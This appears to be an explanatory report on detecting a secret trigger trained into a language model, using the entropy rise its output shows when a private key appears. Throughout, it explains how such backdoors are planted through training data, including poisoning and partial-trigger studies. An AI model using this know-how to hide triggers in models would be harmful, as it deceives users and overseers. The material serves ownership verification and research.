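# Detecting a secret trigger in a language model by the entropy of its output

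## Background: triggers, output distributions and entropy

The owner of a language model can train a hidden mark into it. The model writes ordinary text until a secret string, the private key, appears in the prompt, and then it produces near-random words. To test a suspect model, the owner can send it the same prompt with and without the key and compare the entropy, a measure of randomness, of the outputs. If entropy is much higher with the key, this suggests that the suspect is a copy of the owner's model.

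In *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers*, Masrani, Akbari and colleagues (2025) put such a mark into GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and had it continue the opening "Hello, I'm a language model". With no key in the prompt, the continuation was fluent and included "I've written many posts over the last few years". Next they inserted a wrong key, which had the same form as the private key but which the model had not been trained to react to. The text stayed fluent and included "with everything from Python to JavaScript to Ruby". When they inserted the private key, the continuation contained stretches like "the will itort, theand on of of andi".

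GPT-2's text can be fluent without being sensible. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation page for the original model, gives samples from the same opening, including "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts". The model rambles with or without a mark, so the first two continuations are about what one should expect. The third differs in kind, and the difference is in the probabilities from which the model draws its words.

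### From scores to a next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

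pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Those four numbers are the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.

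Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if all the logits are equal, every token gets the same probability. Jurafsky and Martin show how probabilities approach this limit by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 10 the four probabilities become 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, and at 100 they all round to 0.25. Raising the temperature flattens every prediction the model makes. The marked GPT-2 has added "passthrough" layers that copy their input unchanged on ordinary text and flatten the predictions only when the private key is in the prompt. When the key is present, each sampled token depends little on the words before it and becomes part of the context for the next one.

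### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948 as

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with the convention that a token of probability 0 contributes nothing. With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit is the nat.

If one token has probability 1 and the rest have 0, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, as in a fair coin toss, the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Entropy reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N tokens of a vocabulary are equally likely. For GPT-2 the maximum is ln 50,257, or about 10.82 nats, with each token having a probability of roughly 0.00002. The four-word example above has an entropy of about 1.21 nats, compared with a maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its distribution is quite flat because the vocabulary is so small.

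"Near-uniform output" here means a next-token distribution whose entropy is close to the maximum. The printed breakdown of GPT-2 does not look like a sample from such a distribution. If each of its roughly 45 tokens were drawn uniformly from 50,257 possibilities, the chance of seeing any token twice would be about 2 percent, and most of the text would be rare fragments. The actual sample repeats "with" and "of" and contains little except the most common English words and punctuation marks. Perhaps the sampling program kept only the most likely tokens at each step, which is a common setting, or perhaps the marked model still favoured frequent words. A reader therefore cannot tell from the text alone how close the distribution was to uniform, and would need the probabilities themselves or an estimate of them from many samples.

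A related quantity, perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to each token of a given text, so text that the model predicts well has low perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give every text a perplexity of 50,257.

### Triggers as marks of ownership

A trigger is an input pattern that switches on behaviour a model otherwise does not show. Security researchers call the hidden mechanism a backdoor and first studied it as a form of attack. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data and so gains control over the model's output.

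An owner can also plant a backdoor in their own model for a harmless purpose. If only the owner knows the trigger, a model that reacts to it in the expected way probably descends from the owner's. Masrani and colleagues trace this use of backdoors to work on image classifiers in 2018. Any reaction works if it is rare enough to recognise. One of their comparison methods trains a model to emit the sentence "THIS MODEL IS WATERMARKED". Testing for particular words is awkward when the model's job is to output a label or a number. Testing for a rise in entropy requires only a distribution over possible outputs.

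A model watermark, unlike the better-known text watermark, is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the watermark. In the usual text watermark, as described in the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the sampling program raises the logits of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary as the text is generated. A detector later checks whether a passage contains suspiciously many tokens from that part. Someone who copies the weights and runs them with a different sampling program gets text without this watermark. Some researchers have also trained text watermarks into the weights, but Xu and colleagues report that these fade quickly under further training.

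The field has no settled terminology. Xu and colleagues classify trigger-based marks as "model fingerprinting". Nasery and colleagues also call them fingerprints, and use "model watermarking" for detecting text that a model generated. In this report, a marked model is any model that carries the hidden modification, whatever term its designers use.

### Who runs the test

Masrani and colleagues describe an owner who distributes copies of a model to clients and trains a different private key into each copy. A client may then fine-tune its copy (train it further on data for a particular task). Later, the owner finds a service that seems to run the same model and wants to know whether it does. The owner usually has only black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading outputs through an API (the interface a service offers to other programs) without seeing the weights. With white-box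 access, the owner could inspect the weights and the code.

Language models are sometimes leaked or reused without credit. Xu and colleagues recount that an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of a business partner had leaked. A separate key in each partner's copy could have shown which partner's copy it was. Also in 2024, a team released Llama3-V, which derived from someone else's open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without giving credit. The team withdrew it after public criticism.

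Both of those models were public. A host who keeps the weights on a private server is harder to catch, and designers now plan for this kind of opponent. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes an adversary who holds the full weights, serves the model as a black box and may know that it contains a mark, but not what the mark looks like. Such a host can retrain or compress the model to try to erase the mark, or refuse prompts that look odd.

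The owner measures the output entropy twice, once for the prompt with the key in it (the keyed prompt) and once for the same prompt without it. The entropy change is the first value minus the second, and a keyed prompt counts as a detection when this change reaches a threshold γ. Judging the whole model requires a further rule for how many detections are enough. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses such a rule, though it tests for secret answers instead of entropy. The owner counts the prompts that draw the secret answer and declares the suspect a derived model once their share reaches a level fixed in advance. A derived model need not match the original exactly, so a fine-tuned copy should still count.

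### Three ways to be wrong

A test of this kind can miss a copy, and it can raise a false alarm in two ways.

| Model under test | String in the prompt | Correct result | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Private key | Detection | False negative |
| Marked | Wrong key | No detection | Wrong-key false positive |
| Unmarked | Private key | No detection | Unmarked-model false positive |

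The two false positives are easy to confuse because papers tend to call both of them "FP", but they come from different experiments. To measure the wrong-key rate, a researcher tests the marked model with wrong keys. Masrani and colleagues draw a fresh wrong key for every prompt, count how often the entropy change reaches the threshold, and report the result as their false positive rate. To measure the unmarked-model rate, a researcher tries the private key on many models that have no connection with the owner.

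The consequences differ too. If wrong keys often work on a marked model, a user may set off the breakdown by accident with a serial number or a password. An outsider might also make up a string, show that the model reacts to it, and claim to be the owner. Where each client's copy has its own key, a false positive from client B's key on client A's copy points the owner to the wrong client. Someone who runs an unrelated model is affected only by the unmarked-model rate, since an error there means they are wrongly accused of theft.

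Other researchers also require a good mark to avoid this second error. Nasery and colleagues ask for "uniqueness", meaning that a model without the mark should be unlikely to give the secret response. For reliability, Xu and colleagues require that unrelated models not respond to the trigger and that ordinary queries not activate the mark in a model that has it. The second requirement is close to the wrong-key test, though a wrong key is probably a harder test than an ordinary query because it resembles the private key more than everyday text does.

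A low wrong-key rate may not indicate a low unmarked-model rate, because Masrani and colleagues insert wrong keys into ordinary text during training, which pushes down the marked model's wrong-key rate. An unmarked model has had no such training, so its entropy may well rise when a meaningless string appears in the middle of a sentence. Only tests on unmarked models can show whether it rises as far as the threshold. A high wrong-key rate doesn't imply a high unmarked-model rate either. A badly trained marked model might react to every random string, giving a wrong-key rate of 100 percent, even if the private key had no effect on any unmarked model.

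The unmarked-model rate also matters more when an owner tests more services. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, five of which run copies, and the test catches all five but wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked models. The owner then makes five correct accusations and about ten false ones, and would still make those ten if the wrong-key rate were zero.

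## Training a model to answer a key with near-uniform output

Masrani and colleagues mark a model by adding a few layers to a finished network and training them on two kinds of text. If the text lacks the private key, the new layers should pass on their input unchanged. If it contains the key, the model should give every token in the vocabulary the same score.

### Where the extra layers go

GPT-2, like almost every current language model, is a transformer. It represents each token in the prompt as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the standard design. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The hidden state keeps the same length throughout. After the last layer, a prediction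 head turns the hidden state into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Masrani and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Each layer's output is the same size as its input, so an extra layer fits between any two existing ones without changing the rest of the network.

In the names of the marked models, PTL stands for "passthrough layer", and each digit is the number of an original layer, counting from 0, that has a new layer added in front of it. PTL-1 has one added layer, between the first and second original layers. PTL-147 has three, in front of layers 1, 4 and 7, and PTL-13579 has five. Masrani and colleagues built these three versions of both GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model with about seven billion weights. They also built PTL-1, PTL-135 and PTL-358 from BERT, a 2018 Google model that encodes text instead of continuing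 it.

### Two ways to make a layer copy its input

Copying is easy for a transformer layer because each of its parts adds something to the hidden state instead of replacing it. For an input x and an output y, the computation is

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

where Norm rescales the numbers. If attention and the feed-forward part both produce zeros, then y = x.

*LLaMA Pro* (2024) expanded Llama 2 7B from 32 layers to 40 and set the last weight matrix in each part of the eight new layers to zero, so before any further training the larger model gave exactly the same output as the original. It then froze the original layers and trained the new ones on computer code and mathematics. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) initializes an added layer in the same way.

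Masrani and colleagues instead train their passthrough layers to copy, and the layers do so only approximately. Their method has one advantage over starting the layers at zero, as LLaMA Pro does, because it penalizes a layer for altering ordinary text throughout training. LLaMA Pro's new layers may stop copying as soon as training begins, and must do so to learn anything.

### Which weights change

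In the BERT experiments, Masrani and colleagues trained the passthrough layers, BERT's last layer and the prediction head, and froze the rest of the original weights. They report that unfreezing the last layer and the head improved their results. In their general description of the method, they also train the head along with the added layers.

Deleting the added layers therefore would not restore the original model. The head has also changed, so the output on ordinary text could differ even if every passthrough layer copied its input perfectly. The original weights can also learn part of the reaction to the key, and much of that reaction survives when an attacker deletes the added layers and retrains the model.

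### The target

Masrani and colleagues write the behaviour they want as a function with two cases. For a prompt c and a vocabulary V with |V| tokens, the probability of the next token should be

- the probability that the original model would give it, if c does not contain the key;
- 1/|V|, whichever token it is, if c contains the key.

The key stays in the context while the model writes, so the second case applies to every token of the continuation, not just the first. A neural network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, so Masrani and colleagues describe the trained model as a smooth approximation of this function. The switch comes from the model's weights rather than from code that checks for the key, so a wrong key can sometimes trigger it.

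### The loss, term by term

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. Here it is

L = E_clean[ CE + (1/|K|) Σᵢ MSE(hᵢ, h̃ᵢ) ] + λ E_keyed[ MSE(u, c) ]

E_clean is the average over samples without the private key, and E_keyed is the average over samples with it. K is the set of positions with passthrough layers, hᵢ is the hidden state that enters the added layer at position i, and h̃ᵢ is the hidden state that leaves it. The vector u holds the model's logits, and c is a vector of the same length with every entry equal to 1/|V|.

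CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. At each position in the text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the four-word example from the background section, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08, so the loss is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". This term trains the marked model to predict ordinary text well.

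Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two lists. If the hidden state had only four numbers and a passthrough layer turned (2, −1, 0.5, 3) into (2.1, −1, 0.3, 3), the squared differences would be 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0, and the MSE would be 0.0125. A perfect copy has an error of 0. Masrani and colleagues call this part of the loss self-supervised because the correct output is the layer's own input, so nobody has to label any data.

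The two terms for clean text overlap, but they constrain different things. Cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with the text, and a model could score well on it while its probabilities drifted away from those of the original model. The copying term keeps the hidden states at each layer close to the original's. If copying were exact and the last layer and head were unchanged, the output would equal the original's, and the first case of the target would hold exactly.

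The last term applies only to keyed samples. It pulls all the logits towards the same value but does not constrain the intermediate hidden states, so on these samples the added layers can distort those states in any way that brings the logits closer together.

### Why equal logits give a uniform distribution

If all N logits equal some number a, softmax gives each token a probability of

exp(a) / (N × exp(a)) = 1/N

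and a cancels out. The value 1/|V| in the loss is therefore an arbitrary choice as far as the probabilities go, and 0 or 7 would have served too. It happens to be the probability that each token should end up with, which makes the formula look as if it compared probabilities, but the comparison is between logits. This is probably just as well. If a model put all its probability on one token of GPT-2's vocabulary, the mean squared error between its probabilities and the uniform distribution would be only about 0.00002, which gives training very little to work with.

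In their published paper, Masrani and colleagues plot the logits of a marked GPT-2, but the caption places the peak for keyed prompts at 1 and the text places it at 0. 0 fits the formula better, since 1/50,257 is close to zero. The next-token distribution would be the same in either case.

With a vocabulary of four words, the target for each logit is 1/4. This example illustrates what happens when training gets close to the target without reaching it.

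| Stage | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2, 0.9, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.443, 0.328, 0.148, 0.081 | 1.212 | 0.478 |
| Nearly flat | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.275, 0.262, 0.237, 0.226 | 1.383 | 0.006 |
| On target | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 0 |
| Flat at another value | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 22.563 |

The logits in the second row differ by up to 0.2, but the entropy is only 0.003 nats below its maximum. When the differences are small, this shortfall is about half the variance of the logits, meaning their mean squared distance from their own average. The variance in that row is 0.00625, which gives a shortfall of about 0.003 nats. The last row has a huge error but maximum entropy because all its logits are shifted by the same amount. Such a shift raises the loss but does not change the softmax output.

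The rule about small differences fails when a few logits stand far above the rest, and in a large vocabulary this barely raises the loss. If all of GPT-2's 50,257 logits are on target except one that is 10 too high, the mean squared error is 100 divided by 50,257, or about 0.002, which is lower than in the "nearly flat" row. But that token has a probability of about 30 percent, and the entropy drops from 10.82 nats to about 8.1. This is still far higher than the entropy of fluent text, so an entropy test would work, but a sample from the distribution would repeat one word over and over. Leftover peaks of this kind may partly explain why the printed breakdown of GPT-2 consists largely of "with", "of" and "and".

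### Building the keyed samples

The training text comes from the same kind of corpus as the model's pretraining data. Masrani and colleagues used BookCorpus, a collection of books, for BERT, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for GPT-2 and Llama 2. They keyed a sample by inserting the private key at a random position in a passage. In their listed settings for BERT and GPT-2, half of the samples are keyed. In the formula, λ controls this balance, and λ = 1 gives an even split if every sample counts equally.

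The key is placed at random positions in the training passages because the owner will later put it at a random place in a test prompt. If the key appeared only at the start of training passages, the model might not react to it in the middle of a sentence.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a key in the middle of a passage can affect only the predictions after it. The published loss does not separate the predictions before the key from those after it. A sensible program would flatten only the later ones, because flattening the earlier ones would train the model to give near-uniform output on text in which no key has yet appeared, directly opposing the loss terms for clean text.

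Since the samples are unlabelled running text, the owner does not need to know what clients will use the model for. Some rival methods do require that knowledge. Masrani and colleagues tested one that learns its trigger from a labelled dataset for a particular task, and its mark was often weak on other tasks.

### Wrong keys as counterexamples

If the clean half of the data were plain text, only the keyed samples would contain a meaningless run of letters and digits. The model could then reduce its loss by giving near-uniform output for any such string, and nothing in its training would penalize this.

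In the BERT runs, Masrani and colleagues prevented this shortcut by inserting a random wrong key into each clean sample. Clean and keyed samples then both contain a meaningless string and differ only in which string it is. If the model flattens its output for a wrong key, both clean-text terms of the loss go up. Memorising the wrong keys doesn't help either, because new ones keep appearing, whereas the private key is the same in every keyed sample.

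They describe training with wrong keys only for BERT. However, they also used wrong keys, "for fair comparison", when they trained a competing method to emit a fixed sentence, and that method appears among their GPT-2 results. So the GPT-2 versions were probably trained with wrong keys too.

If every clean sample did receive a wrong key, the BERT models never saw plain text while learning the mark, so they had to generalize to it from text containing a wrong key. This seems likely to work, since the frozen layers already handle plain text well, but it differs from the published formula, in which the clean samples come straight from the original corpus.

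Other researchers have also trained models to give correct answers to inputs that resemble the trigger. In *Double-I Watermark*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on questions such as "Does the following sentence begin with a fruit?" The training answer was "Yes" when the sentence began with the letters "ms", and the correct answer, "No", when it began with another pair of letters, such as "kp". *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used a bandana as the trigger to make a face recognition model misidentify whoever wore it, but other accessories sometimes had the same effect. After the experimenters added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas and retrained the models, false positives fell substantially but did not disappear.

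A language model may not need wrong keys as counterexamples in its training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a trigger of three Latin-sounding words made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. After a few batches made up entirely of triggered text, the model sometimes also switched for a similar-looking phrase, though it still behaved normally without any trigger. After further training on ordinary text without lookalikes, it again responded correctly to the lookalike nearly 100 percent of the time. Ordinary text was apparently enough to teach the model to tell the two apart. Masrani and colleagues do not report a run without wrong keys, so it is unclear how much training on wrong keys contributed to their low wrong-key rate.

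### Near misses

Another limitation of random wrong keys is that they hardly ever resemble the private key closely. The two keys printed in the paper, both shortened, begin b189e3 and 5650a3. They look like hexadecimal strings, which use 16 symbols, and two random strings of this kind agree in about one position out of 16. Training on random wrong keys therefore teaches the model to ignore strings that are wrong almost everywhere, but teaches it little about a string with a single wrong character or the first half of the private key on its own.

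A BERT model can react to part of a trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, trained one to misclassify film reviews that contained the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The full sentence caused the model to misclassify 96 percent of reviews. "I have watched this movie with my friends" did so for 94 percent, although the model had never trained on the shorter version as a trigger. An unmodified model made the same mistake about 7 percent of the time. "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" caused only 40 percent to be misclassified, so some parts of the sentence mattered more than others.

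To stop partial triggers from working, they chose three words from the sentence as the trigger and trained on counterexamples that contained only two of them. On film reviews, the average rate at which partial triggers worked fell from 64 percent to 8 percent, while the full trigger still worked on 96 percent. At the same time, they limited training to the numbers that represent the three trigger words, so the counterexamples may explain only part of the improvement.

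Near misses can also occur by chance when the trigger is short. Of the 675 two-letter strings other than "ms", 50 differ from it in just one letter, so about 7 percent of the strings drawn at random for the method of Li and colleagues would be near misses. With a long key this almost never happens, so an owner worried about near misses would have to make them on purpose, for instance by changing one character of the private key and putting the result into clean samples.

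### The variant for BERT

BERT turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called its encoding, and has no next-token logits to flatten. A client then trains a small classifier on these encodings, for example to sort reviews into positive and negative. The owner does not know which labels the client will use.

For BERT, Masrani and colleagues therefore apply the last term of the loss to the encoding. On keyed text, each of the encoding's M numbers should equal 1/M. They used BERT's base version, where M is 768, so each number should be about 0.0013. If training succeeds, every keyed text has the same encoding, so the classifier cannot tell a good review from a bad one.

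A classifier that receives the same encoding every time will give the same answer every time, but that answer could be a confident "positive" rather than a near-uniform output. The value of the constant made no difference to softmax, but a value close to zero probably helps make the classifier's output near-uniform. A simple classifier multiplies the encoding by a set of weights and adds a fixed number for each label. When the encoding is close to zero, the products are usually small, so the scores depend mostly on the fixed numbers. If these are similar, the probabilities are similar too. But the client trains the classifier after the owner has handed over the model, and nothing in the loss controls those numbers.

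Entropy can also rise much less with two labels, because its maximum is ln 2 (0.69 nats), compared with 10.82 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary.

### Training cost

Masrani and colleagues trained the BERT versions for 10,000 steps with 40 samples per step (400,000 samples in total), and the GPT-2 versions for 100,000 steps with 8 samples per step (800,000 in total). They also trained Llama 2 7B for 100,000 steps. For BERT and GPT-2, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rose to 0.00002 over the first 500 steps and then declined linearly.

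BERT took 3.05 hours to train with one added layer and 3.13 hours with three. The paper gives no times for GPT-2 or Llama 2. For comparison, Masrani and colleagues trained all of BERT's existing weights to react to a key, with no added layers, which took 3.49 hours. Freezing most of the network saved only about a tenth of the time because the computer still has to run every sample through the whole network and trace the error back from the output, through the frozen layers, to the earliest added one.

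NeuBA, an older method, took 14 hours. It trains all of a model's weights to produce uninformative encodings when one of six mathematical symbols appears. The quickest method in the comparison took just over one hour, but it needs labelled data for a task.

Three hours is far less time than training a model from scratch takes, but the owner must repeat the process for every client, because each copy has its own key. Marking 50 copies of BERT would take about 150 hours on the same equipment. The paper does not establish how long this would take for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

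### Training without the copying terms

To find out what the copying terms contribute, Masrani and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with passthrough layers twice, once with the full loss and once without those terms. The entropy of the model's output on clean text settled more quickly with the copying terms.

This is expected, because without the copying terms, the training signal for an added layer near the bottom of the network comes only from the final predictions, after the layer's output has passed through all the layers above. The copying term compares the layer's output directly with the output it should produce. The entropy on clean text had to settle, which suggests that the added layers did not begin as exact copies, or that the keyed samples disturbed them early in training.

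The experiment gives evidence about training speed on one model. The copying terms do not seem necessary for the reaction to the key, since Masrani and colleagues trained all the existing weights of a GPT-2 without them and it still reacted to its key almost every time. The terms protect the model's behaviour on ordinary text. A zero start like that of *LLaMA Pro* might protect it with less training, because the added layers would copy perfectly from the first step and would only have to avoid getting worse. Masrani and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

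## Measuring entropy and setting the threshold

The test reduces each prompt to one number, the entropy change, and compares it with the threshold γ. Masrani and colleagues compute this number from the model's next-token distributions as it writes. At position t of a completion, the distribution depends on the prompt c and on the tokens already written, and it has an entropy Hₜ. The average over the T tokens of the completion is

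H(c) = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

The entropy change is the average for the keyed prompt c′ minus the average for the plain one:

ΔH = H(c′) − H(c)

Suppose the plain prompt is "The quick brown fox jumps" and the model continues with "over the lazy dog". The four output tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 nats. With the key in the prompt, the first four output tokens have entropies of 10.6, 10.8, 10.7 and 10.7 nats. The averages are 0.15 and 10.7 nats, so the entropy change is 10.55 nats.

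A short limit on the completion's length works best. After "dog" and a full stop, the next sentence could be about anything, so a longer completion raises the average entropy for the plain prompt. The owner has to set some limit anyway, because a near-uniform model almost never produces the token that ends a text.

The average also depends on which completion the model sampled. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) deals with the same randomness by averaging over four sampled responses to each prompt.

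### Why a difference and not a ratio

Masrani and colleagues considered dividing the two entropies instead of subtracting them. They chose the difference because it always lies between −ln |V| and ln |V| (±10.82 nats for GPT-2). The ratio has no upper limit, which makes it hard to choose a threshold.

| Prompt and inserted string | Entropy without string | Entropy with string | Difference | Ratio |
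|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable prompt, private key | 0.01 | 10.8 | 10.79 | 1,080 |
| Open-ended prompt, private key | 2 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Predictable prompt, wrong key | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 20 |

The wrong key barely affects the model, but its ratio is higher than the private key's on the open-ended prompt, so no threshold on the ratio would accept the private key there and reject the wrong key. If the difference is used instead, any threshold between 0.19 and 8.8 would separate the two.

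### Predictable prompts

Masrani and colleagues recommend prompts that largely determine the answer, such as "Generate the first five prime numbers." If the entropy starts near zero, it can rise across almost its whole range. They expect an owner will often need only one such prompt, though they used larger sets in their experiments to measure detection rates.

Text watermarks need the opposite kind of prompt. Bahri and Wieting compare the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a haiku about a hiking trail. The haiku leaves the model more freedom in choosing words, so a watermark that nudges those choices is easier to detect in it. They also point out that training a model to follow instructions often leaves its output with little entropy, which makes text watermarks harder to detect. This should help a test that looks for a rise in entropy, since the starting point is lower.

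For the BERT experiments, Masrani and colleagues used an existing model to discard test samples on which the plain output was uncertain or wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure the test because a real owner also chooses the prompts, but the detection rates would probably be lower on arbitrary text.

### The narrow range of a two-label classifier

The BERT classifiers in these experiments choose between two labels. Masrani and colleagues dropped the "contradiction" label from two datasets that had three, and kept only two topics from each news dataset. With two labels, entropy cannot exceed ln 2 (0.693 nats), so its room to rise shrinks quickly as the classifier becomes less sure of its plain answer.

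| Probability of the preferred label on plain text | Entropy (nats) | Largest possible entropy change (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

When a marked GPT-2 model works as intended, its entropy changes by many nats, so a wide range of thresholds would give the same results. For a classifier with two labels, a threshold γ of 0.3 would miss every keyed prompt on which the classifier was only 80 percent sure to begin with. The choice of γ therefore matters more for classifiers, and a value that suits one kind of model does not work for the other.

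### Choosing the threshold

Masrani and colleagues choose the threshold γ with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each possible threshold, they plot the detection rate with the private key against the false positive rate with wrong keys. They pick the threshold whose point on the curve is closest to (0, 1), where a perfect test would detect every keyed prompt with no false positives.

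The distance to that point is the square root of FP² + (1 − D)², where FP is the false positive rate and D the detection rate. Here are three thresholds for an imaginary classifier:

| γ (nats) | Detection rate | Wrong-key false positive rate | Distance to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

The rule selects a threshold of 0.3. It gives equal weight to missing a keyed prompt and reacting to a wrong key, which is fine for comparing methods in a paper. But an owner about to accuse someone may prefer 0.5, which misses only 6 percent more of the keyed prompts and produces one thirtieth as many false positives. The owner can repeat a missed test with another prompt more easily than they can take back a false accusation.

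The usual alternative is to set a tolerable false positive rate in advance, say 0.1 percent, and use the lowest threshold that meets it. This requires many negative examples. If none of n wrong keys reaches the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 percent confidence), so an owner would need to test about 3,000 wrong keys with no false positives to support a claim of 0.1 percent. The limit also applies only to the kind of error that the negative examples represent, so to limit false accusations against unrelated services, the owner has to calibrate with the private key on unmarked models.

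Masrani and colleagues do not report the values of γ they chose, and they do not mention using separate data to choose the threshold and to measure the rates. Using the same samples for both makes the results look better than they would on new samples, though probably only slightly, because the method has a single adjustable number and the test set is large. Bahri and Wieting avoid this problem by calibrating their detectors on one dataset and testing them on another.

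### What a service reveals

If the owner can see all the logits, they can compute the entropy directly from the formula. Few commercial services return all the logits. Some return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, a developer can request them for up to 20 tokens per position.

The twenty highest log-probabilities put limits on the entropy, because no unreported token can be more likely than the twentieth. The entropy is lowest if the remaining probability is concentrated on as few tokens as this cap allows, and highest if it is spread evenly over all the unreported tokens. The limits for GPT-2's vocabulary are as follows.

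| Output | Probabilities of the top 20 tokens | Entropy lies between (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | One at 0.95, the other 19 sharing 0.04 equally | 0.36 and 0.45 |
| Mixed | 0.02 each | 3.9 and 8.4 |
| Uniform | 0.00002 each | 10.82 and 10.82 |

The limits are wide only in the middle case. At the two extremes, which a working mark should produce on a predictable prompt, they pin down the entropy almost as well as the full distribution would. Even in the middle case, the lower limit is far above the entropy of a confident answer.

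By late 2026, however, the leading models mostly did not offer log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests and the temperature setting unless the "reasoning effort" is "none". That option is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Log-probabilities have been unreliable even with reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported server errors from several GPT-5 models when they asked for two or more alternatives per token.

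Google has moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt, a user on Google's forum, later reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces an error message indicating that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support them either.

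These companies are unlikely to be the suspects in an ownership dispute. But a smaller host that returns only text now looks ordinary, so an owner cannot treat missing log-probabilities as a sign of guilt and needs a test that works without them.

### Estimating entropy from text

For this situation, Masrani and colleagues suggest estimating the entropy by sampling with Laplace smoothing. The owner sends the same prompt many times and counts how often each token comes first. Only the first token gives repeated draws from a single distribution, since the second depends on what the first was. Laplace smoothing then adds 1 to the count of every token in the vocabulary, including those that never appeared. With n samples and a vocabulary of N tokens, a token that appeared nᵢ times gets the probability

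pᵢ = (nᵢ + 1) / (n + N)

Masrani and colleagues do not say how many samples this would take. Applying the formula to 100 samples and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens shows a serious problem.

| First tokens in 100 samples | Entropy without smoothing (nats) | Entropy with add-one smoothing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The same token every time | 0 | 10.818 |
| A different token every time | 4.605 | 10.824 |

With smoothing, a model that always gives the same answer appears almost perfectly random, because the formula mixes 100 real observations with a uniform distribution of 50,257 imaginary ones, one for each token. The largest entropy change the owner could measure is less than 0.007 nats, so a threshold of 1 nat, which would work well with the full logits, would never produce a detection.

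The smoothed values are still in the right order, so an owner could in principle set γ at 0.003 nats if calibration and testing both used 100 samples. But the values would then indirectly measure how often the samples repeat, and would no longer measure entropy in any useful sense.

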